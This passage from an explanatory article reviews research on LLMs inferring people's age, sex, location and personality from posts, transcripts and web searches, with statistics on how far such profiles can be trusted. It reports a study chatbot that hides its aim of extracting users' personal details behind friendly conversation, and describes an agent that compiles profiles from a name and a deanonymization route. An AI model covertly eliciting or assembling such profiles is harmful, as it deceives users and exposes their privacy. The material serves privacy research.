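Any of these steps could be wrong. The writer may have been shopping for someone else, or may have watched repeats of the series ten years later. But an LLM can still guess, and more posts would give it more chances to confirm or correct its first guess.

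### The test on 520 Reddit profiles

To find out how often such guesses are right, Staab and colleagues randomly selected 520 Reddit users and used 5,814 of their comments, from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. The researchers read the comments and recorded whatever they could work out about eight attributes. They rated, from 1 to 5, how certain they were of each label and how hard it had been to find.

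The researchers then gave the comments to nine LLMs and asked for three guesses per attribute, in order of likelihood. The models had less information than the researchers, who could see the name of each forum and use a search engine for the hardest cases. The test counted only the 1,066 labels that the researchers had been at least "quite certain" about, and GPT-4 did best.

| Attribute | Labels in the test | GPT-4's first guess right |
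|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |
| All eight | 1,066 | 85.5% |

With three guesses, GPT-4 was right 95.2% of the time. Some of its wrong answers were close to the right one. For example, it tended to answer "low income" for people who had no income, and its accuracy on income rose to 87% with a second guess.

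The LLM's speed and low cost matter as much as its accuracy. The researchers took about 112 hours to label the profiles. They estimate that the LLM was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster, which would cut the time to about 28 minutes. Someone who would once have had to hire staff to profile a whole forum can now do it overnight with an LLM.

GPT-4 scored 85.5% on a test that covered only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 520 people). For age, the test covered 120 people. The researchers couldn't find enough evidence to label the rest, so GPT-4's accuracy on them is unknown. The score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 can work out 85.5% of the facts about a random Reddit user.

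About a quarter of the original labels also had the lowest difficulty rating, which usually meant that the writer had more or less stated the fact. But GPT-4 did more than copy such statements. The researchers could find 51 labels only from the name of a forum, such as one about Houston, and GPT-4 got many of these right from the comments alone.

A more serious problem is that the answers treated as correct were guesses. If a researcher and GPT-4 both assume that a writer who talks about football is a man, the test counts GPT-4's answer as right even if the writer is a woman. Memorisation could also have been a problem, since LLMs learn from large parts of the internet, including Reddit. Staab and colleagues checked for this and found that the models could reproduce only a few common links and quotations.

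Larger models did better, with Meta's Llama 2 right 51% of the time in its smallest version and 66% in its largest. As with the image models in the previous section, the ability to profile people seems to grow with general ability, so models can gain it without developers aiming for it. Hardly any of the models refused. A later section covers the refusal test and attempts to disguise the text.

### A chatbot that asks the questions

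An LLM can also draw out information that a person hasn't posted. Staab and colleagues built a chatbot whose public task was to be good company and whose hidden task was to find out where the user lived, how old they were and whether they were male or female. After each message, the chatbot wrote a summary of what it had worked out, which the user would not see, and used it to plan its next reply. Such a chatbot might, for example, complain about the cold and ask about the weather where the user is.

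Testing this on real people without telling them would have been unethical, so the researchers had GPT-4 play the users as well. They gave it 20 invented profiles and told it not to reveal the private details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot correctly inferred location 60.3% of the time, age 49.6% and sex 67.9%, or 59.2% overall.

The location result is impressive because there are thousands of possible places. The result for sex is much weaker, since random guessing would be right about half the time. The simulation may also be a poor guide to real conversations. The same model played both sides, and it may be unusually good at spotting clues it wrote itself. Real users might become suspicious, but they might also say far more than a simulated user told to keep quiet.

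Real users reveal a great deal about themselves to chatbots, even when the chatbot doesn't steer them to. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. The typical user revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

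### Checking against people's own answers

The volunteers had also reported their own age, gender and country, so Zaman and Garimella could check an LLM's inferences against those reports rather than a researcher's guesses. They removed messages in which people stated such facts ("as a single mother..."), left out people with ten messages or fewer, and gave the message histories of the remaining 1,057 people to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

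The results were clearly worse than GPT-4's on Reddit. The model's F1 scores, out of 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It misclassified half of the women as men, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It also got the country wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain.

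The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model tended to label people who discussed technical topics as men, those with technical skills as Western, anyone who wrote fluent English as American, and people with up-to-date interests as young. If a 50-year-old woman in Lahore asked for help with a Python script, the model could therefore label her a young American man. The error would be a minor nuisance if an advertiser used this profile to choose which advertisements to show her, but more serious if a bank used it to verify her identity.

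Zaman and Garimella used a different model from Staab and colleagues, removed direct statements and studied people from countries that are probably less common in the model's training data. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that Staab and colleagues' figures are inflated. For most people, more text made little difference to predictions of country and gender, because the first 5% of a history contained most of the signal.

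A test on PANDORA, the collection of Reddit comments described earlier, gave much better results. PANDORA's age and gender labels come from the users themselves, so they don't depend on another reader's guess either. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the comments of 208 users, after removing any comments that stated the answer. When asked directly, the model was right 92.1% of the time.

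This test was easier because the users had written an average of 450 comments each, and because an age range counted as right if it contained the person's true age. Still, the result suggests that an LLM can be very accurate for people who post a lot in English on a site like Reddit. It is harder to infer these traits for someone who has asked ChatGPT eleven questions in Portuguese.

### Which posts give someone away?

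A person who learns that an LLM can guess their age from 450 comments can't do much about it without knowing which comments led to the guess. Khan and colleagues built GraphProfiler, published in September 2026, to identify those comments.

GraphProfiler first has an LLM read each post separately and pick out people, places, activities and the relationships between them. One post might connect the writer to a night shift and another to a nursing exam. The program joins these into a network and links each item to the post it came from. To estimate an attribute, it retrieves the relevant part of the network and asks the LLM for an answer and the items that support it. It then follows those items' links back to the original posts.

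The researchers tested GraphProfiler on PANDORA and on SynthPAI, a collection of more than 7,800 artificial comments. LLMs with invented identities wrote the SynthPAI comments in the style of Reddit, so that anyone could study profiling without exposing a real person. All the methods in the table used GPT-4o.

| Method | Right on SynthPAI | Right on PANDORA | PANDORA users it could process |
|---|---|---|---|
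| Asking the LLM directly | 88.7% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| AutoProfiler, an earlier multi-step method | 88.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |
| GraphProfiler | 86.7% | 84.6% | 100% |

GraphProfiler was therefore less accurate than simply asking. Its advantages are the links and its ability to handle long histories. Seven people's histories were too long for GPT-4o, but this will probably matter less with newer models, which accept longer texts.

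For the typical PANDORA user, GraphProfiler cited only 2.6% of the comments as evidence for age and 3.1% for gender. For someone with 450 comments, 2.6% is about twelve. To test whether these comments mattered, the researchers gave the LLM only the cited comments. It was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when it received the same number of random comments from the same person. Removing the cited comments also reduced accuracy much more than removing random ones.

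The gap between 51.9% and 84.6% matters to anyone who hopes to protect their privacy by deleting posts. A few comments reveal much of the information, but the rest of the history evidently contains clues too. A student who deletes a complaint about an exam may still have dozens of posts about cheap pasta and shared kitchens, which also hint at student life.

### Transcripts of speech

LLMs can also profile people who talk more than they write, because software can transcribe podcasts and meetings. A transcript omits the pitch of a voice but keeps the speaker's choice of words. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much transcripts reveal about speakers, using the SPARC collection of podcast transcripts from more than 12,500 people.

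In one study, researchers gave an LLM about 200 words by one speaker and 20 utterances by another, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the two were to share a trait. They measured the error rate at the cut-off score where the LLM wrongly matched people as often as it missed true matches. Guessing would give an error rate of 0.5, and a perfect LLM would have an error rate of 0. When the two texts came from different podcast episodes, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had an error rate of 0.27 for accent, 0.38 for sex and 0.46 for age group.

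Comparing two people is harder than labelling one, so an error rate of 0.38 is better than it sounds. Suppose a program gets each speaker's sex right 75% of the time. It will be right about whether two speakers match if it gets both of them right or both of them wrong, which happens 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. Its error rate would be 0.375, about the same as GPT-5 mini's.

The result for age is harder to interpret because the age labels are poor. The labels came from software that estimated the speakers' traits from their voices. When three people listened to 50 recordings for each trait, their majority judgement agreed with the software 98% of the time for sex and 88% for accent, but only 64% for age. The LLMs may have done badly on age because the transcripts contain few clues, or because many of the labels were wrong. The accent test was crude, since it distinguished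 only North American speakers from everyone else.

The transcripts were more useful for telling whether two texts came from the same person. With a cut-off strict enough to produce only 1% false matches, GPT-5 mini recognised 28% of the true ones. Such a match can also reveal traits, because someone who links an anonymous transcript to a podcast host whose age is on Wikipedia can look it up instead of inferring it.

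### From a name to a profile

In all these tests, somebody had already collected the person's words. An LLM agent, a model that can use tools such as a search engine and decide what to do next, can also collect them. In *Profiling for Pennies* (May 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer that starts with only a person's name and organisation.

The agent writes search queries and scores each result for relevance, new information and likely value. It opens the promising pages, extracts passages and photos that seem to be about the right person, and adds, corrects or deletes facts in a growing profile. It then looks for gaps in the profile and writes new queries to fill them. If it finds that someone studied computer science, for example, it may search for their code on GitHub.

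Chen and colleagues tried this on 30 computer scientists who had consented. Human experts researched the same people, and the researchers checked every fact by hand.

| | Facts per person | Share of facts right | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
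| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |

The researchers report that profiling a person costs under $3 and takes under ten minutes, with more than 90% of the facts correct. Of the versions in the table, only the one with GPT-4o took under ten minutes, but GPT-4o refused to profile 30% of the people, compared with about 3% for Gemini.

A profile that is 93% right still contains about seven false facts per person, and the GPT-4.1 version had about 21. The human experts found far less but made no mistakes. False facts might not matter to a stalker, but an employer who reads that an applicant left a previous job in disgrace can't easily tell whether it is true.

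The volunteers were also easy targets. Chen and colleagues chose computer scientists as a worst case because they have publication lists, university pages and unusual combinations of name and employer. An agent would find less about a plumber called John Smith, and more of what it found would be about other people with that name.

Many of these facts are already public, and the agent mainly brings them together. Chen and colleagues describe how this could unmask an anonymous account. Someone posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first paper at a conference, with their name covered. In another post, they praise the food near campus, and the site displays their city. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of papers with the authors and their universities. If only one first author on the list is from that university, the agent has the person's name. A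 graduation year on their university page would then give a better estimate of their age than any analysis of their writing.

### Personality from social media posts

LLMs have improved personality estimates much less. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) studied 1,000 Facebook users who had taken a 100-question personality test through the myPersonality app. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's 200 most recent status updates, in batches of 20, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits. They repeated this three times and averaged the scores.

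The correlation with people's own answers averaged 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 overall. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) tested newer models on two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. The correlations were slightly lower, even after they combined the estimates from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first column of figures below comes from the 2013 Facebook study, whose program counted words, phrases and topics.

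| Correlation with self-report | Trained program, 2013 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Italian posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The older program did better on every trait except agreeableness, but it was trained on data from tens of thousands of volunteers, while the LLMs used no labelled examples. The main change is in who can make such an estimate. A company once needed a large research project to reach a correlation of 0.35, and now an individual can reach about 0.3 with a chatbot. These correlations can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 85.5% on Reddit, for reasons given in a later section.

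The studies used different people and questionnaires, so the comparison is imperfect. The Italians answered only ten statements, two per trait, which makes their scores noisier and probably lowers the correlations.

The results only partly support Peters and Matz's suggestion that the estimates were more accurate for women and younger people. GPT-4's scores were closer to women's own answers than to men's on three traits, and closer to men's on extraversion, but the correlations were about the same for both. This can happen if, for example, a model rates every man one point too low on agreeableness but still ranks the men in the right order. The advantage for younger people appeared with GPT-3.5 but not with GPT-4.

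The models also rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, although people's own questionnaire answers showed no clear difference on these traits. Women did score higher than men on neuroticism in the questionnaires, but the models missed this difference.

For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had filled in a short questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' own answers at 0.30 on average, about the same as GPT-4's. The sample is small, but the result suggests that much of the gap between LLMs' ratings and self-reports comes from the difficulty of judging someone else.

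Marengo and colleagues found that LLMs' estimates match one another much more closely than they match the people described. After the researchers combined estimates from several points in time, the correlations between the two models ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. Each person's estimates also stayed fairly stable over two years. The models must therefore be detecting something lasting in how people post, such as a cheerful tone. But a cheerful tone on Facebook may reflect what someone wants their relatives to see as much as how they feel.

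### Personality from interviews

Facebook posts are short and written for an audience, so a long conversation might reveal more. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about their recent lives and difficult experiences, and 518 of them had also completed a ten-statement personality questionnaire.

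Three LLMs did poorly at estimating people's answers to each statement. The best correlation for a single statement was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", and the best for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. No other trait reached 0.15 with any model, and some correlations were negative. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. The models gave almost the same scores when the researchers repeated the request, so they weren't guessing at random.

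A larger series of tests, in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025), also had discouraging results. GPT-4 and four small open models were asked whether each Big Five trait was present or absent in student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit comments. Only 13 of the 135 experiments reached an F1 score of 0.5 for both "present" and "absent". More detailed prompts made the models answer "present" more often, whether or not this was right. No model consistently beat the best programs from before LLMs.

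This test was hard because the researchers submitted the Reddit comments one at a time, and half of them were 25 words or shorter. The night-shift worker's post is longer than that, yet no psychologist would diagnose neuroticism from a complaint about a vending machine. Four of the five models were also small enough to run on a home computer. The results are a good reason not to use such a model on a single comment, but they don't show what a stronger model could do with a writer's whole comment history.

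The most encouraging evidence comes from people talking about their own thoughts. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial LLMs either spontaneous streams of thought or daily video diaries. The models' personality scores agreed with self-reports about as well as or better than ratings from programs trained for the task and from people who knew the participants. Averaging the scores of all seven models worked best. The scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, whether they had received a mental health diagnosis.

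It isn't clear why these results are so much better than those from the interviews. Someone who records their passing thoughts may reveal more than someone who answers questions about a fire or an illness. Averaging seven models also cancels out some of their individual errors. The questionnaire in the interview study was as short as the Italian one, so even a very good judge of character would have had trouble predicting its scores.

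### When the model runs the interview

A chatbot can ask people questions to assess their personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each participant. In one, it began by asking whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after a long, exhausting day. A second LLM read all the conversations and scored each participant on the Big Five personality traits. The correlations between these scores and those from a 50-statement questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

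These are the highest figures so far for an LLM without special training, but only 33 people took part. With so few, the true correlation for openness, which the study measured at 0.46, could easily be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.69. Participants rated the chatbot's profiles as accurate as their questionnaire results, giving both about four out of five. That shows people would accept such profiles, but like the ratings Crystal collected from its users, it is weak evidence that the profiles are right.

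A larger experiment, described by Di Cursi and colleagues, supports the basic finding. Heinrich Peters, Moran Cerf and Sandra Matz had 600 Americans talk to GPT-4, which played different roles. When its role was to assess personality, the average correlation was about 0.44 to 0.45. When it acted as an ordinary assistant, its estimates were the least accurate. A company that wants personality profiles from its chatbot therefore has a reason to make it ask users personal questions.

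The improvement is unsurprising because these conversations resemble questionnaires. Someone who says they would rather be alone after a hard day has nearly answered a questionnaire item about extraversion. The chatbot's questions elicit this information, so less inference is needed, much as a program needs little inference to report a writer's age when a post contains "I'm 31".

### Newer models and extra training

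The newest model in these personality tests is GPT-5 mini, from August 2025. There appears to be no published personality test of the leading models of late 2026. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (October 2026), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues returned to the 518 interviews and found that GPT-5 mini's estimates were still weak and inconsistent. But GPT-5 mini is a small, cheap model, so its results are limited evidence of what the strongest models can do.

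Training made a much larger difference. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, on 80% of the interviews and the participants' questionnaire scores, then tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlations reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for written answers to open questions, where untrained LLMs performed worst.

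A correlation of 0.72 is far above the limit of 0.42 to 0.48 that Novikov and colleagues considered credible. The model may have achieved it largely by recognising which group each person belonged to, rather than by detecting personality. The interviews came from five earlier studies, whose participants included firefighters, first-year students and people with multiple sclerosis, and each group answered different questions. A trained model could easily learn to recognise firefighters from their talk of emergency calls. If firefighters scored higher on conscientiousness than students, the model could give every firefighter a high score and every student a low one, and reach a good correlation without distinguishing between people within either group. Testing the model on each group separately would show whether this happened.

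## How far can a profile of one person be trusted?

IBM's average correlation of 0.33 with self-reports describes a whole group, so it takes some arithmetic to see what it means for one person.

The usual calculation assumes that predicted and true scores follow a normal model, in which most people are near the middle on both scores, extreme scores are rare, and the link between the two is equally strong at every level. Real scores fit this model only roughly. Novikov and colleagues note that questionnaire scores usually form a bell curve, but one with steps, because a questionnaire has a limited number of possible totals.

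Suppose a program sorts people into those above and those below the median, the point that splits a group in half. Under the normal model, the share of people below the median on both the predicted and the true score is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, a formula given by Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*. The same share is above the median on both, so adding the two gives:

chance of the correct side = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

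For r = 0.33, arcsin(r) is about 0.336. Dividing by π gives 0.107, so the chance is about 61%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Customers are often more interested in people with high scores. The last column of the table shows what happens if a program flags the 20% of people with the highest predicted scores.

| Correlation | Example | On the correct side of the median | Flagged people who belong in the top fifth |
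|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Guessing | 50% | 20% |
| 0.05 | IBM's service on interviews, average | 52% | 22% |
| 0.33 | IBM's method on tweets, average | 61% | 35% |
| 0.48 | Highest credible limit for any trait | 66% | 42% |
| 0.84 | Age from Facebook posts, 2013 | 82% | 68% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the Facebook volunteers were mostly young and their ages didn't follow a bell curve.

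At a correlation of 0.33, a program that flags 200 people out of 1,000 as very extraverted is right for 69 of them and misses 131 of the 200 who are actually in the top fifth. About 63 of the people it flags are below the median, including 17 in the bottom fifth.

### The range around one score

A profile usually gives a single number without showing how far off it could be. IBM's method did best on neuroticism, with a correlation of 0.42. Participants in the study by Arnoux and colleagues had an average neuroticism score of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

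Suppose the program's prediction for someone is one standard deviation above its average prediction, at the 84th percentile of predictions. The best estimate of their questionnaire score is then 0.44 + 0.42 × 0.19 = 0.52. The standard deviation around that estimate is 0.19 × √(1 − 0.42²) = 0.17, so 95% of people with this prediction have questionnaire scores between about 0.18 and 0.86. Without any prediction, the range would be 0.07 to 0.81, so the prediction moves the range up but narrows it by only 9%.

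Predictions further from the average are more likely to place someone on the correct side of the median, but few people have very extreme ones. At a correlation of 0.33, someone whose prediction is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people's, has a 76% chance of actually being above the median.

Kennaway (1998), in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction*, calculated that a correlation must be about 0.99 to place people on the correct side of the average 95% of the time. No personality test reaches that, even when people take the same questionnaire twice and their two scores are compared.

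A profile with more parts is also more likely to contain an error. The night-shift worker's profile was "female, high openness, low extraversion". At the accuracy of the 2013 Facebook study, gender would be right about 92% of the time, openness about 64% and extraversion about 62%. If the errors are independent, all three are right for only 0.92 × 0.64 × 0.62 = 37% of people.

The errors may not be independent, because predicted traits tend to correlate with one another. Novikov and colleagues found that they do so more strongly than the questionnaire scores. In one study of software developers, two dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in all five predicted traits. A profile with five scores may therefore contain much less than five separate pieces of information.

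### Why an error of 0.12 says so little

IBM's mean absolute error of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, looks much less impressive when compared with the error of a program that gives everyone the average score.

If scores follow a bell curve, giving everyone the average score on each trait would have produced about the same error as IBM reported in its Twitter study. On a bell curve, the average distance from the middle is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. The standard deviations in the study were 0.12 for openness, 0.15 for conscientiousness, 0.18 for extraversion, 0.13 for agreeableness and 0.19 for neuroticism. They average about 0.15, which gives an error of about 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12.

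The two figures may come from different samples. The standard deviations describe the 1,323 people in the Twitter study, while Hickman and colleagues quote the error from IBM's later documentation. If the people in IBM's sample differed more from one another than those in the Twitter study, guessing the average would have given a larger error, and 0.12 would be more impressive. The comparison also assumes that both figures use the same scale.

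The service had still learned something. With a correlation of 0.33, the error should shrink to √(1 − 0.33²) = 94% of the error from guessing the average. That is a drop from 0.123 to 0.116, and both round to 0.12. Even a correlation of 0.48 would reduce it only to 0.11. Mean absolute error is barely lower for a good personality program than for a useless one, so a company that reports it should also report the error from guessing the average.

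### Rare groups and false alarms

Age and gender classifiers are more accurate, but a high accuracy can still mislead when the group of interest is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a site's users are minors and that a classifier is right about 95% of minors and 95% of adults. Among 1,000 users:

| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 95 | 5 | 100 |
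| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 people flagged, 45 are adults, or about a third. The classifier makes mistakes about only 5% of adults, but there are nine times as many adults as minors. The chance that a flagged person is really a minor is:

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.68

The same classifier would be wrong about 84% of the people it flagged if only 1% of users were minors, and about 5% of them if half were. In the original example, an "adult" result is much more reliable than a "minor" result, since 855 of the 860 people not flagged are adults.

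A company that knows only the 95% figure can't tell a flagged user how likely the flag is to be right. It also needs to know what share of its own users are minors, and a test set with equal numbers of minors and adults doesn't provide that.

### Why percent correct and correlation can't be compared

GPT-4 got 85.5% of the labels right in the Reddit test by Staab and colleagues, while its personality scores for Facebook users had a correlation of 0.31 with self-reports. These two figures can't be compared directly, because a correlation isn't a percentage of right answers.

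A correlation also can't be converted into a single percentage, because the result depends on the question. The table shows the results for three questions about extraversion, all using the same set of predictions, with a correlation of 0.33.

| Question | Right answers | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person above or below the median? | 61% | 50% |
| Is this person above or below the median? (only people in the true top and bottom fifths) | 69% | 50% |
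| Is this person in the top fifth? | 74% | 80% |

The program does worse than answering "no" every time on the third question, even though that is where it looks best. The second question is easier because it leaves out people near the middle, as some personality studies do.

Correlations can mislead because they depend on how varied the group is. Suppose a program's age estimates are typically off by four years. Among people whose ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, the correlation between estimated and actual age would be about 0.94. Among students with a standard deviation of five years, it would be 0.6, even though the estimates are just as accurate.

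To put studies on one scale, Novikov and colleagues simulated ten million people for each possible correlation and calculated the other measures from the results. They had to leave out 16 of the 44 studies that passed their check for careful testing, because those 16 reported only average errors.

### When the labels come from the same posts

The arithmetic so far assumes that the published accuracy is right. That figure can be too high if the people who label the test data read the same posts as the program.

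An annotator can label only people whose posts contain clues, so a test that uses those labels leaves out everyone else. Suppose that 250 out of 1,000 people mention something that reveals their gender. A program is right about 90% of those 250 and does no better than a coin toss on the other 750. It is right about 225 + 375 = 600 people, or 60%, but its measured accuracy on the labelled people would be 90%.

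In the Reddit test, GPT-4's first guess of age was right for 94 of the 120 people with an age label. Another 400 people had no label, so its accuracy for the whole group could be anywhere from 18%, if it was wrong about all 400, to 95%, if it was right about all of them. Both extremes are unlikely, but the test can't narrow the range.

Annotators and programs can also make the same mistakes. Novikov and colleagues describe a study in which a program scored 300 users of the photo site Flickr from the pictures they had marked as favourites. The program's scores correlated with strangers' impressions of the users at 0.54 to 0.70, but with the users' own answers at only 0.22 to 0.28. When it placed users above or below the median, the program agreed with the strangers 68% to 75% of the time and with the users themselves 57% to 59% of the time.

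The higher figures therefore measure only how someone's favourite pictures strike other people.

### How much of the error is the questionnaire's?

Self-reports avoid the problem of shared clues, but they are noisy. When people take the same questionnaire twice, their scores correlate at 0.67 to 0.85. By the formula above, only 73% to 82% of people would fall on the same side of the median both times.

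Even a program that measured everyone's true traits perfectly would disagree with the questionnaire whenever the questionnaire was wrong. Its correlation with the questionnaire scores therefore can't exceed the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. For reliabilities of 0.67 to 0.85, that limit is 0.82 to 0.92. Novikov and colleagues point to a study that reported perfect classification for three of the Big Five traits, which is suspicious because even the same test given twice doesn't produce exactly the same results.

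The ceiling hardly affects current programs, because they are so far below it. Dividing IBM's correlation of 0.33 by 0.82 or 0.92 gives an estimated correlation with the true trait of 0.40 or 0.36. This raises the chance of placing a person on the correct side of the median from 61% to 63% or 62%.

A poor questionnaire also can't explain the service's results on video interviews. Hickman and colleagues found that answers to different statements about the same trait agreed well, with a consistency of 0.83 to 0.92 out of 1. The noise in those answers is far too small to reduce a strong correlation to 0.05.

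### Do computers know people better than their friends do?

The best-known claim that computers can judge personality comes from Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. They used data from 86,220 volunteers who took a 100-question personality test. A program predicted the volunteers' scores from their Facebook Likes, the pages and products they had clicked to approve of. Its predictions correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the ratings of Facebook friends who filled in a questionnaire about them.

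According to the University of Cambridge, the program needed 10 Likes to do better than a colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, so a spouse would still have done better than the program for many people.

The program's lead over friends was real but small. In *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, published by Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests, one of the study's reviewers wrote that friends would be right 74.5% of the time about whether someone was above average, and the program 78%. These figures use a shortcut, 1/2 + r/2, where r is the correlation, which overstates accuracy for traits measured on a scale. EJP Blog's *Does a correlation say anything about an individual* explains that splitting such scores at the median weakens the correlation by over a third.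 The arcsine formula gives about 66% for friends and 69% for the program.

The reviewer also notes that the friends and the program had picked up largely different things. The friends' ratings still correlated with the volunteers' answers at 0.42 after adjusting for the program's predictions, and the program's predictions did at 0.38 after adjusting for the friends' ratings, so the best estimate would use both.

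The comparison also favoured the program because Youyou and colleagues treated the volunteers' own answers as correct and had trained the program to predict them, while the friends described someone they knew. If a volunteer claimed to be organised but was always late, a friend who recognised this would be scored as less accurate. Hickman and colleagues cite research on hiring in which ratings by colleagues, family and friends had about twice the predictive value of self-reports.

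However, the program's scores also predicted things like drug use, political attitudes and health, in some cases better than the volunteers' own personality scores did. This is stronger evidence that the scores are useful than their agreement with a questionnaire. But Likes can reveal such things directly, whatever the person's personality. For example, liking a political party's page reveals someone's politics.

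Later research doesn't support the claim for computers in general. In *Digital data and personality*, Hinds and Joinson (2024) combined 42 studies of computer predictions and found an average correlation with self-reports of 0.30. Human judges' average correlations, across 30 samples with 24,124 people, ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. This isn't a direct comparison either, because the humans and computers mostly judged different people from different information. Still, the results suggest that the program in the 2015 study was unusually good, and that a typical one does worse than a human judge.

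What a comparison with friends shows also depends on how accurate the friends are. In the study by Peters and Matz, Facebook friends were only about as accurate as GPT-4, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4's scores at just 0.28. A program that is as accurate as friends like these is still a poor judge of one person.

### Why weak predictions still pay

An advertiser doesn't need to be right about any particular person. Suppose a company wants to show a festival advertisement to a million very extraverted people. If it picks a million people at random, about 200,000 of them will be in the top fifth for extraversion. If it picks the million with the highest predicted extraversion, and the predictions have a correlation of 0.33 with actual scores, the number rises to about 350,000.

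Suppose 2% of very extraverted people who see the advertisement buy a ticket, compared with 1% of everyone else. Random advertising sells 4,000 + 8,000 = 12,000 tickets, and targeted advertising sells 7,000 + 6,500 = 13,500. The company sells 1,500 more tickets even though it is wrong about 650,000 people, because each mistake wastes only one advertisement. An employer who used the same scores to reject applicants would make mistakes just as often, but the applicants would be the ones harmed.

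Profiling more people can reduce some kinds of error, but not a consistent bias. The models Peters and Matz tested wrongly rated women as more extraverted than men. If a company used such a model to profile a million women and a million men, the results would contain the same false gap, and the large sample would make it look more certain.

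## Who uses such profiles, and what harm can they do?

Advertisers, employers, online platforms and scammers can all use estimates of a person's traits. It may seem odd to call this a privacy problem, because they often work from public posts. The night-shift worker posted publicly about the vending machine and the unfinished novel, so a company can read the post without breaking into an account.

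But the worker shared a complaint about a vending machine, not a personality profile. This kind of difference is the basis of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that each flow of information should follow the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms cover who the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. A patient may tell a doctor about a drinking problem to get treatment. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is still true, but it has reached the wrong recipient on the wrong terms.

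This test doesn't depend on whether the information is secret, so even the use of a public post can fail it. Friends who read the night-shift post may gather that the writer is tired and bookish, which is roughly what the writer expected. A recruiter who turns the post into an extraversion score is using it in a setting with different norms.

The theory is harder to apply to inferences than to medical records. People broadly agree on what a doctor may repeat, but not yet on what a chatbot may conclude from two years of someone's questions. An inferred trait also has no sender, since the worker never told anyone "I have low extraversion". *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a message separately from the conclusions a system draws from it. Someone writes a message for one situation, but the claims a system infers about them can be used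 in others.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that the low cost of profiling with LLMs ends the "practical obscurity" that protected people when searching through years of posts took too much effort.

### How a few facts single someone out

In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released the hospital records of state employees, with names removed but date of birth, sex and postcode left in. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll for Cambridge, where the state's governor lived. Six voters had his date of birth, three of those were men, and only one lived in his postcode, so she could use those three details to identify his hospital records.

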